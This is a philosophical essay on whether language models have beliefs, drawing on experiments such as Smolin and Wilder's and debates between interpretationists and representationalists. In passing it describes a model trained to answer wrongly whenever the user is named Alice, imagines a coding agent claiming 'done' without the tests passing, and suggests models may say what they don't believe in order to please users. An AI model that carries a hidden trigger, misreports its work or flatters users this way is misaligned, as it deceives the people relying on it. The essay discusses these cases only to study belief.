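*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates which of two kinds of description better suits a system. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An "agent" description names a goal and derives the behaviour from it, such as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two are about equally simple for a thermostat, which may be why philosophers can't agree about it. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the device description is a huge list of weights, while the goal is just to win.

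The calculation starts with many possible devices and many possible agents. Each gets a prior weight, and each assigns a probability to the observed behaviour. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives M_d for the devices as a group and M_g for the agents. If we consider the two groups equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, which still allows over a hundred trillion sets of reactions. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took one of the best steps towards it. For several paths, the table gives the length of the record under each kind of description, converted to bits. A shorter record means a better description.

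| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

A difference of 9.9 bits, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent. The blue balloon shows that a system needn't be very efficient to count as an agent. The simple reaction describes the wall-follower far better than an agent does, even though an observer might well say that it "wants to avoid walls".

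The last two rows show the limits of using the method alone. The agent description of the triangle that changed its mind beats the device description only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without that allowance, it needs 132.9 bits, more than the device description. For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have taken exactly 200 bits, fewer than either description needs. The formula only compares the two descriptions, and its probabilities are calculated on the assumption that one of them is right.

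The choice of prior weights matters as well. In the ideal version of the method, a device's weight falls with the length of the shortest program that describes it. But a program can include a planner, so anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by adding the planner's code. The agent description's advantage over the device description can therefore never exceed the fixed length of that code, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This can make everything look like an agent, so they propose a further penalty on goals. They accept that whether something is an agent is relative to an observer.

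*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method had been tried only in small grid worlds and attempts more complex environments. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether the method can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. If so, a high score for one agent description shows that the description is useful, but we shouldn't expect it to be the only one.

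The grid experiments also didn't test for beliefs, because every agent in them planned with a correct map and only its goal was in question. A triangle that falsely believed there was a gap in the wall would head for the place where it expected the gap. To test for beliefs, we have to hold the goal fixed and infer from the system's behaviour what it takes to be true.

### One number behind sixteen answers

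Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine language models. They gave a model a case in which the answer to a yes-or-no question was unknown, asked about it in 16 different ways, and checked whether a single number could account for all the answers. They call this number z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the answer to the question is yes. They infer z from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

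Each of three domains had 500 cases. In the first, the model read a real patient's profile, including details such as age, blood pressure history and diabetes, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a hidden-role game in which players try to work out who among them is a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player could see, and the unknown was whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

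Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked directly, for example whether to screen this patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, one version might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, another might say that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three once the probability reaches 20%.

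A single number z could account for any set of answers if it could relate to them in any way, because its binary digits could list the answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the probability of choosing the "yes" action to rise with z, as it should for someone who prefers that action when the fact holds and the alternative when it doesn't. They also tied z to the model's stated probabilities, so that a z of 0.3 corresponds to an average stated probability of 30%.

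For the decisions that came with a threshold τ, stated or implied, one version of their formula is

logit P(act | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The constant α allows for a general readiness or reluctance to act, and the slope β says how sharply the choice depends on z. If α is 0, the odds of acting are the odds of z divided by the odds of τ, raised to the power β.

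Suppose the degree of belief z is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the slope β is 2. If the threshold is 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2, the ratio of the odds is 8 and its square is 64, so the model acts with probability 64/65, or about 0.985. If the threshold is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the ratio is 4/9 and its square is about 0.198, so the probability is about 0.165. The thresholds in the experiment only ranged from 5% to 33.3%, so this second case is only an illustration. With the same degree of belief, the model almost always acts at the lower threshold and seldom acts at the higher one. A steeper slope would bring it closer to a strict rule of acting whenever z exceeds the threshold.

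Smolin and Wilder fitted the relation between z and the answers on some of the cases and tested it on others. In one test they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and in another they inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Their choices still rose with z, but weakly and noisily, whereas the choices of strong models came close to following a threshold.

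Neither a second number for each case nor a more flexible curve improved the predictions. For the strongest models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together, so it is a convenient way to find out what such a model "thinks" about questions like these. For weak models, a single stated probability was a considerably poorer guide.

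A rule fitted to age, blood pressure and diabetes might predict a model's answers about kidney patients quite well, with no mention of belief. Smolin and Wilder compared their predictions with guessing and with the average answer to each prompt, but not with such a rule. Their transfer tests are therefore more important evidence, since a rule about blood pressure could not predict answers about werewolves. They fitted the formula on two ways of putting the decision and predicted the third, then fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, the ranking of cases remained almost perfect, and z still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for the weaker models lost much of their accuracy, so any pattern in their answers was more specific to the wording or domain.

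This is good evidence that strong models answer such questions as if they had a stable degree of confidence, but it covers only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. The analysis also dropped every case in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. This left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and may make some of the weaker models look better than they are. A short program that calculated a risk score and compared it with the threshold would pass the test perfectly, and the test doesn't settle whether this kind of predictive success is enough for belief.

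### When the answer changes with the prompt

A common objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that their answers depend on how the question is asked. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it that pays 2 to 1, it is unclear which response reflects what the model believes, and perhaps it has no belief about the event.

People are inconsistent in the same way, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. Some of the inconsistency in their results is also systematic. Weaker models often needed a higher z before they would act when the choice came as a bet, which we can describe as one degree of belief combined with a different threshold for bets. This might be ordinary caution about risk. Inconsistency would count against attributing beliefs if a model rated patient A as more likely to be ill than patient B, but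 accepted the bet on B and refused the same bet on A, and such reversals followed no pattern. Then no single z would predict both kinds of answer. The systematic shifts had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the objection further, although they are interpretationists themselves. They argue that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so if a hungry dog ignores a bowl of food, we can infer that it probably doesn't know the food is there. With a language model, we may be unsure of both the belief and the desire, and if the model only converses, there are no other actions to compare with what it says. The payoffs in Smolin and Wilder's prompts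 supply the missing desire, provided that the model really adopts the goal in the prompt.

The context can change the belief too. Smith and colleagues used the instructions that precede a conversation to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept to this and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In another set of tests, the instructions put the model in far-fetched scenarios, and a single request to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, while the scenarios only gave it a part to play. If so, we can't establish a belief in one conversation and assume that it carries over to the next.

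Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment shows how much a model's answers to the same case can vary. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about each of 30 cases five separate times without stating a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. In a larger version with all 16 prompts, answers that followed one piece of reasoning predicted other answers that followed the same piece better, and sometimes much better, than they predicted answers that followed a different piece. Predictions across different pieces still usually beat guessing.

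Some of the confidence therefore seems to belong to the trained network and some to the particular conversation. A person who thinks about a Werewolf game on two occasions may also reach two different views, and believe each one at the time. This variation between conversations is a reason to specify which conversation a belief attribution is about. It rules out the attribution only if the answers within that conversation are also inconsistent.

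We should vary the wording of a question and the evidence separately. If talk of beliefs is predictive, the model's answers should stay roughly the same when we only reword the question, and new evidence should shift them all in the same direction. Suppose a user's message implies that Dr Okafor is a woman. If the model then writes "she" in a letter, chooses "Ms" on a form that offers no "Dr", and picks out the right person in a description of a photograph, we can predict all three by attributing one belief to it. If it writes "she" only when the question contains the word "pronoun", describing that habit will predict its answers better than attributing a belief.

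### Habit or belief

Some behaviour looks as if it depends on a belief when it is only a conditioned response, a reaction to a cue learned through training. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as though it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to go out, but more probably it has learned that whining opens the door. We can test this by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A dog that was trying to change the owner's beliefs should try something else, while one with a habit will go on whining.

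Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues note that the model is more likely just producing the response it was trained to give than trying to mislead Alice. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model wanted to mislead Alice, it should also act on other signs that she is the one asking, such as a remark about her job earlier in the conversation. It might leave out a helpful fact when it had no chance to state a false one. And it should behave differently if Alice had said that she would believe the opposite of whatever it told her. A model that had only learned a response to the name would do none of this, and would probably give wrong answers to a different Alice.

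For the doctor sentence, the cue is the word "doctor" and the evidence is whatever the story implies about the person. We can separate them by writing four kinds of story, with or without the word and with or without a detail showing that the person is a woman. If "he" follows "doctor" even when the previous sentence mentions her pregnancy, the model is following a habit. If "he" disappears whenever the story contains such a detail, however phrased, yet is just as common for a person who "finished her rounds" as for one who "finished his rounds", something is wrong with our stories, because "her" already shows that the person is a woman. Test materials can quite easily give away the answer like this, which can make a habit look like a belief or a belief look like a habit.

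We can also change the goal while keeping the evidence the same. A belief doesn't dictate any particular action, so the same belief should produce different behaviour when the task changes. A model that believes the doctor is a man should write "he" when asked to continue the story, and should leave the doctor out when asked to list every character who might be the missing woman. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds work the same way. A z of 0.15 should lead the model to recommend screening at a threshold of 5% but not at 33.3%, whereas a fixed reaction to the patient's profile would produce the same recommendation at both.

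A defender of the conditioned-response account can always add another reaction, such as one for pregnancy, one for lists of missing women, or one for each threshold. No single experiment rules this out, and a long enough list will match any behaviour already seen. But each addition makes the description longer without predicting the next new case. The belief description is the better account, by the measure we started with, if it keeps predicting new cases without additions. If it needs an exception for every second answer, the list of habits is better, and "the model assumes the doctor is a man" was only a loose description of one of those habits.

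## Whether successful prediction makes the belief real

Suppose a model passes every test of the doctor sentence. It writes "he", calls the doctor Robert, corrects itself when the story contradicts this, and keeps behaving as the belief description predicts in cases nobody had in mind when writing it. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model assumes that the doctor is a man. One thinks there is nothing left to find out, while the other thinks we have found a good way to predict the model but don't yet know whether it assumes anything.

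The first person is an interpretationist. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good enough explanation is therefore sufficient, whatever is inside the system. It is also necessary, so no internal state can make up for behaviour that the belief fails to explain. For an interpretationist, having a belief consists in behaving in a way that the belief explains, so predictive success isn't evidence of belief in the way that a fever is evidence of an infection.

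Dispositionalism, a view similar to interpretationism, holds that believing something is being disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats the two views as differing mostly in emphasis, since both judge a system by what it would do, though interpretationists stress that the behaviour must make sense as rational.

### What counts as explaining well

Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether it predicts accurately enough, whether it does so in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and whether its predictions are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to apply, but it fails the second standard because we can only tell when the apple has this desire by waiting for it to fall. A person's desire for coffee lets us predict that they will go to the café, stop after a few cups and probably want coffee again tomorrow.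 Atomic physics would be more accurate, but we can't use it to find out whether a friend wants coffee.

People can misjudge whether attributing beliefs to a system is the best way to predict its behavior. After an hour with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, someone might insist that only beliefs could explain its replies. Lederman and Mahowald think this person would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its replies better, including its mistakes.

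Language models are a harder case. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, it may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation that starts from the training data and the weights is correct, but nobody can use it to predict the next answer. If we instead suppose that the model believes Lu is a French historian, we can predict the next answer at once. This kind of hypothesis can be useful even when the model makes something up. If the model states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it then places Lu in Chicago and Oslo, the hypothesis no longer explains its answers about Lu. If the model were this inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would say that it has no beliefs.

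It is also possible to explain too much. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, observes that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so we need some standard for what the system ought to believe and how its beliefs ought to guide it. One such standard, for simple decisions, is that a belief should sum up everything the system knows about the unknown fact:

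P(action | belief, fact) = P(action | belief).

Suppose a model deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease has a degree of belief of 0.3 that the patient is ill. It should then be equally likely to recommend screening whether or not the patient is actually ill. If knowing whether the patient is ill still helps us predict the recommendation, the model is using information that the supposed belief leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting conditions of this kind.

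### Neither a thing in the head nor a fiction

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that Dennett called himself a "mild realist". He thought that a belief is a real pattern in what a system does, and that it needn't correspond to any separate item inside the system. This view lies between two simpler ones. A strong realist thinks that a belief is an internal state that causes behaviour, so anyone who ascribes a belief is guessing about the system's internal workings. A fictionalist thinks that the ascription is false but worth pretending to accept.

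In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, yet its position determines whether the chair will tip over. He contrasted centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but there is no reason to care where it is. Dennett thought beliefs, like centres of gravity, belong in our description of the world because they are useful for prediction.

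A drawback of this position is that there may sometimes be no fact about what a system believes. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same system, each with some predictive success, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right. A strong realist can say that one of the interpreters has misdescribed the system's internal workings.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a more confident version, "objective interpretationism", in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Goldstein explained it in a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, who had called such mental states merely "as if". Goldstein argued that tectonic plates exist if and only if the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help to explain what geologists observe. In psychology, the data are behaviour. If the best theory of a chatbot's behaviour includes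 beliefs, the chatbot has beliefs in as full a sense as the Earth has plates, even if nobody finds structured representations inside it.

The blogger answered that we infer the existence of plates as things that push and grind against one another, which is more than Goldstein claims for beliefs. This seems right. The analogy has a further difficulty, because geologists also use data from beneath the Earth's surface. If a theory of plates predicted every earthquake but drilling and seismic waves showed no plates, they would look for another theory. Goldstein's analogy supports interpretationism only if psychologists may ignore data from inside the system, which opponents of interpretationism dispute.

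### Libraries and new names

Someone who denies that language models have beliefs needs another explanation of what they do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea "bibliotechnism", the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

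If that is right, any meaning in a model's text must come from people. Similarly, the name "Shakespeare" in a reprinted book refers to the poet because a chain of copying leads back to an author who was writing about him. The name would still refer to him in a copy nobody intended to make, such as one produced when the page blew into a faulty photocopier.

Models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can account for them. They imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with a random one. "Plato was born in 1564" is false, and perhaps new, but it means something because the words come from human text and the program preserves the sentence's structure. If a program that strings random words together happens to produce a sentence, that sentence means nothing, like letters the wind has blown into sand. Language models resemble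 the first program, since they produce intelligible text after training on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain by copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had ever called him that, no chain of copying connects it to him. In their second case, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text could have referred to them.

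Perhaps the meaning comes from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training may have tied its words to human aims. But models without that training can apparently do the same task.
- The developers may have intended the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But then one team's chatbot would produce meaningful names, while the same network, built by another team to measure the probability of sentences, would not.
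- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, with no user behind it.
- The reader may supply the meaning. This is the most promising suggestion, but it is too generous. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from it, yet the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

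On a standard theory that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person introduces a new name by intending to use it for something. If ChatGPT intended to refer to Robespierre as "Marion Starlight", that intention would explain how the name refers to him. Interpretationism gives an independent reason to think ChatGPT has intentions, which is that they help explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the interpretationist's sense.

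One can also run the argument in reverse. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they deny that models could plausibly have them and conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the narrower view that only the new names are meaningless. Millière and Buckner describe a middle position, proposed by the philosopher Jessica Pepp, that a new name might require only a primitive ability to have an object in mind, which is less than belief or intention.

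So the argument will persuade only people who are more confident that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre than that ChatGPT lacks intentions. Anyone can observe that the model keeps using the name for somebody with Robespierre's biography, but both sides expected that, and it adds little to the evidence from Lu.

### What a chatbot might want

A belief predicts behavior only in combination with a desire, so an interpretationist who attributes beliefs to a chatbot also has to say what the chatbot wants, which is awkward.

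Frankish began with beliefs, asking ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on the day of the wedding, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, married. The model answered that Balzac was not in Rome, that the bride was in Berdychiv, and that Sally should go there. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted these replies without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could attribute millions of other beliefs to it by the same method.

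Frankish finds no reason to attribute to a chatbot a desire to inform or help anyone. Under the intentional stance, we attribute the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs, since it doesn't have to feed itself or keep friends. Frankish compares it with a chess program. We play chess for fun or company, but the program doesn't, so the simplest motive we can attribute to it is a desire to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot similarly wants only to play "the chat game", in which the player receives messages from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because they have plenty of beliefs but only one goal.

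Frankish argues against saying that the model wants to predict the next word, because we would then have to attribute very detailed beliefs about word sequences to it before we could predict anything, and would be back at the design stance. He objects less to the suggestion that the model has no beliefs about Balzac, only beliefs about which sentences on Balzac make good moves in the game. He suspects that this interpretation would predict the same replies as one that attributes beliefs about Balzac to the model, in which case the two are different ways of saying the same thing. This is a large concession if the question is whether a model has beliefs about the world.

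Frankish attributes more desires to people than to language models because people's talk is part of a much wider range of behaviour. That reason now applies to some models too. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their plan when something fails. Suppose a user tells such an agent to write "done" when all the tests pass. If the agent wanted only to make the right conversational moves, it might settle for writing "done" convincingly, whereas if it wanted the tests to pass, it would keep working even if the user would never notice the difference. We can test which description better predicts what an agent does, and the answer may vary between agents.

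Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious about the result. The user sets the agent's goal, so what looks like the agent's desire may just be the user's instruction. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. Training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests also all influence the agent's behaviour at once, which may leave it with a mix of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

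Goldstein and Lederman avoid part of this difficulty by treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks much of the talk about role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model. Treating conversations separately would help explain why ChatGPT said in another of Frankish's reported trials that Balzac married in Paris, since the two conversations could contain two agents who disagree. But the second agent must also meet the test for belief, by placing the bride in Paris and sending Sally there.

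### The thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle, better known for the Chinese room argument, thought that all of this confused having a mental state with behaving as if one had it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared saying that a person is thirsty with saying that a lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The person has a real desire for water, which Searle called intrinsic intentionality. The lawn only behaves in some respects as if it had one. Searle called this as-if intentionality, and insisted that it is not a kind of intentionality at all. In a third case, words on a page really are about something, but only because people use them that way.

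Searle argued that unless we distinguish having a desire from behaving as if one had it, everything will turn out to have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were working out the easiest route, but nobody believes that it really does either. There must therefore be a difference, and attributing a desire to something does not give it one, however useful the attribution is for prediction.

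Searle's example of the water is a weaker objection to interpretationism than he thought. By Lederman and Mahowald's standards, we shouldn't attribute a desire to the water, for the same reason as in the apple example. Doing so doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't predict at least as easily from gravity and the slope. An interpretationist can therefore exclude streams and lawns without appealing to anything intrinsic. A language model is different because attributing beliefs to it lets us predict things that we can't easily predict in any other way.

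Searle could answer that a very good imitation of thirst is still not thirst, but then we need to know what the imitation lacks. Searle thought it lacks something that brains cause. He tied this closely to consciousness, holding that even an unconscious belief must be able to become conscious. If so, no behavioural test of the doctor sentence could succeed, and the question becomes one about consciousness. Dennett thought people have no such extra ingredient either. Frankish repeats Dennett's complaint that there is no non-arbitrary way to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those that it is merely convenient to treat as having them. Searle's distinction may still be real, but we can't use it alone to tell whether a language model really has beliefs.

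### The machine with all the answers

Ned Block made a more precise objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a first remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour. Yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they made the list.

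Block used the example to argue that sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, but it works equally well against the idea that such conversation is enough for belief. If we ask the machine about Balzac, it will send Sally to Berdychiv, and it will do so again if we reword the question, because the reworded conversation is also on the list. The machine would pass every test we could give it in an hour, although nothing in it connects one stored answer to another.

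Nobody could build a machine of Block's kind, and language models aren't such machines. If there were only two sensible choices at each word, a conversation of 270 words would have about 10⁸¹ versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Llama 3 70B, by comparison, has about 7 × 10¹⁰ weights. Millière and Buckner add that language models demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training data and that their capacity for memorising is limited, although they store some passages word for word.

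This is a good reply to someone who says that a language model is just a giant lookup table, but it doesn't answer Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. Interpretationism is a claim about what having a belief consists in, so an imaginary case can refute it. The standards that exclude ELIZA don't exclude Block's machine. ELIZA's table is short enough for us to use in predicting its replies, but nobody could consult a table with 10⁸¹ entries, so it would be far more practical to describe the machine as believing, for example, that Balzac married in Berdychiv. An interpretationist must therefore either accept that the machine has beliefs or add the condition that the answers mustn't come from a list. That condition is very plausible, but anyone who adds it concedes that a system's internal workings matter to whether it has beliefs.

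Something like Block's contrast occurs in real networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic by which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. At first it memorised its training set, answering every question in it correctly but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and could answer the new questions too, and it then shed the memorised part. Anyone who tested it only on the training questions would have seen perfect answers at both stages.

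The limit on storage matters in practice because new questions separate the two stages. In another experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, researchers trained a model on games of Othello but left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model played the omitted games as well as it played the others. A finite system that succeeds on enough new cases can't be reading its answers off a list, so its behaviour is some evidence of how it works internally. The evidence is limited because many mechanisms lie between a list of answers and a belief, including a large collection of crude rules.

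### What a representationalist wants to see

Representationalists about belief, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that belief depends on a system's internal states. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe this view, a system believes that p only if one of those states has p as its content and affects the rest of the system's processing in the right way. Block's machine fails this test because it stores many sentences but has no state that represents where Balzac married and that it draws on for all its answers about him.

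The two views differ over what counts as evidence. Suppose we ask two models about doctors. The first model's answers fit the belief that the doctor is a man in every new case we try, but researchers search its activation states and find nothing that carries the doctor's gender from one answer to the next. The interpretationist says that this model assumes the doctor is a man, while the representationalist says that it doesn't, or that the researchers should keep looking. In the second model, researchers find a state that clearly carries the information "male", but the model's answers follow it only when the question contains the word "pronoun". The interpretationist ignores the state. The representationalist finds it interesting but will probably not call it a belief either, because a belief has to guide behaviour more widely.

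Instability is therefore a problem for both interpretationists and representationalists. Goldstein and Levinstein think it may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest treating each conversation as a separate agent. They also suggest that unstable answers might serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case a model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. An interpretationist can accept this second explanation only if the goal of pleasing the user predicts which answer each user gets. A representationalist could also check whether the internal state stays the same while the answers change.

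Partly for this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists will find the question easier to settle. We have less behaviour to study in a language model than in a person, but we can record every number the model computes, while nobody can record all of a brain's activity. They think there is already strong evidence that models represent things, but that it is still an open question whether these representations guide action as beliefs do.

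But having access to every number in a model isn't enough to know what each one does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* examines a method that classifies an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention according to which of three sets of functions it performs. The paper argues that even in standard cases, "ecological worries" undermine the use of this method, because it is doubtful that a state does the same thing elsewhere as it does under the researchers' test conditions. To find out, we have to study the model's behaviour in a wider range of conditions, so a representationalist can't skip the behavioural tests.

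### Whether the mechanism makes the belief redundant

Suppose we learn exactly which weights and activation states lead a model to write "he". It might then seem unnecessary to say that the model assumes anything, because the mechanism would already explain the word.

As it stands, this argument would also apply to people. Neurons produce everything people say, but a complete neuroscience wouldn't show that nobody has ever assumed anything. The usual reply is that one can describe the same process at several levels, as Shevlin does with the sense of temperature. Lederman and Mahowald say better methods for looking inside language models shouldn't worry interpretationists any more than brain research does. The methods yield explanations that are accurate but hard to use, so describing a model in terms of beliefs keeps its advantage.

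Lederman and Mahowald also name a case in which the mechanistic explanation is the better one. An n-gram model chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in the training data. Anyone can look up the counts and see why it wrote "plays" after "Shakespeare wrote", and attributing a belief about Shakespeare to it would add nothing. Whether attributing a belief is redundant therefore depends on how usable the mechanistic description is by comparison. This makes part of Lederman and Mahowald's defence dependent on future research. Some mechanisms in large models have already turned out to be simple enough to state in a sentence, like the state representing "rabbit" that steered Claude towards its rhyme.

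A short mechanistic description needn't rule out the belief, however. When physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules, they learned what temperature is in a gas and didn't conclude that gases have none. Similarly, if researchers find a single state that encodes the doctor's gender, changes with the evidence in the story and shapes everything the model writes about the doctor, they will have found out how the model keeps track of what it is described as believing.

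They might instead find a collection of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein mention work suggesting that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of separate rules, each for a particular kind of position, rather than a few general principles. If a model's treatment of doctors worked the same way, we might predict from the rules that it would write "he" for a surgeon whom the story has called Margaret, but not for a paediatrician in the same story. We would not predict the mistake about the surgeon from the belief description. Where we can actually use the mechanism to predict such mistakes, we should prefer it to the belief description, just as we prefer to treat ELIZA as a table.

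## Testing whether an internal state carries information that the model uses

If researchers found an activation state like G0034, which differs between stories about male and female doctors, that difference alone would not show that the model represents the doctor's gender there. Many events inside a machine correlate with something outside it, and most of them don't represent anything.

The philosopher William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks anyone who calls an internal state a representation to explain what job it does, beyond causing whatever happens next. One of his examples is a gun's firing pin, which moves when somebody pulls the trigger and makes the gun fire. The pin therefore carries information about the trigger, and the gun depends on it, yet nobody explains how a gun works by saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thought that many states that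 scientists call representations, including some in neural networks, do no more than the pin does.

*What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (Tim van Gelder, 1995) discusses the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed and calculating how far to turn the valve, but it would need some state that represented the speed. The angle of the arms also tracks the speed, but van Gelder denied that the angle represents it. He thought that talk of representation would add nothing to the two linked equations that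 describe how the angle and the speed continuously affect each other.

Another philosopher, William Bechtel, replied that the angle does stand for the speed, since that is why an engineer would connect the arms to the valve. I find it hard to say who is right. But both sides agree that the angle carries information about the speed and that the machine depends on it, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a state with both of these features is a representation. The tests below look for these two features. A state that fails them is a poor candidate for a representation, but passing them is not enough to show that a state is one.

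### Harding's two conditions

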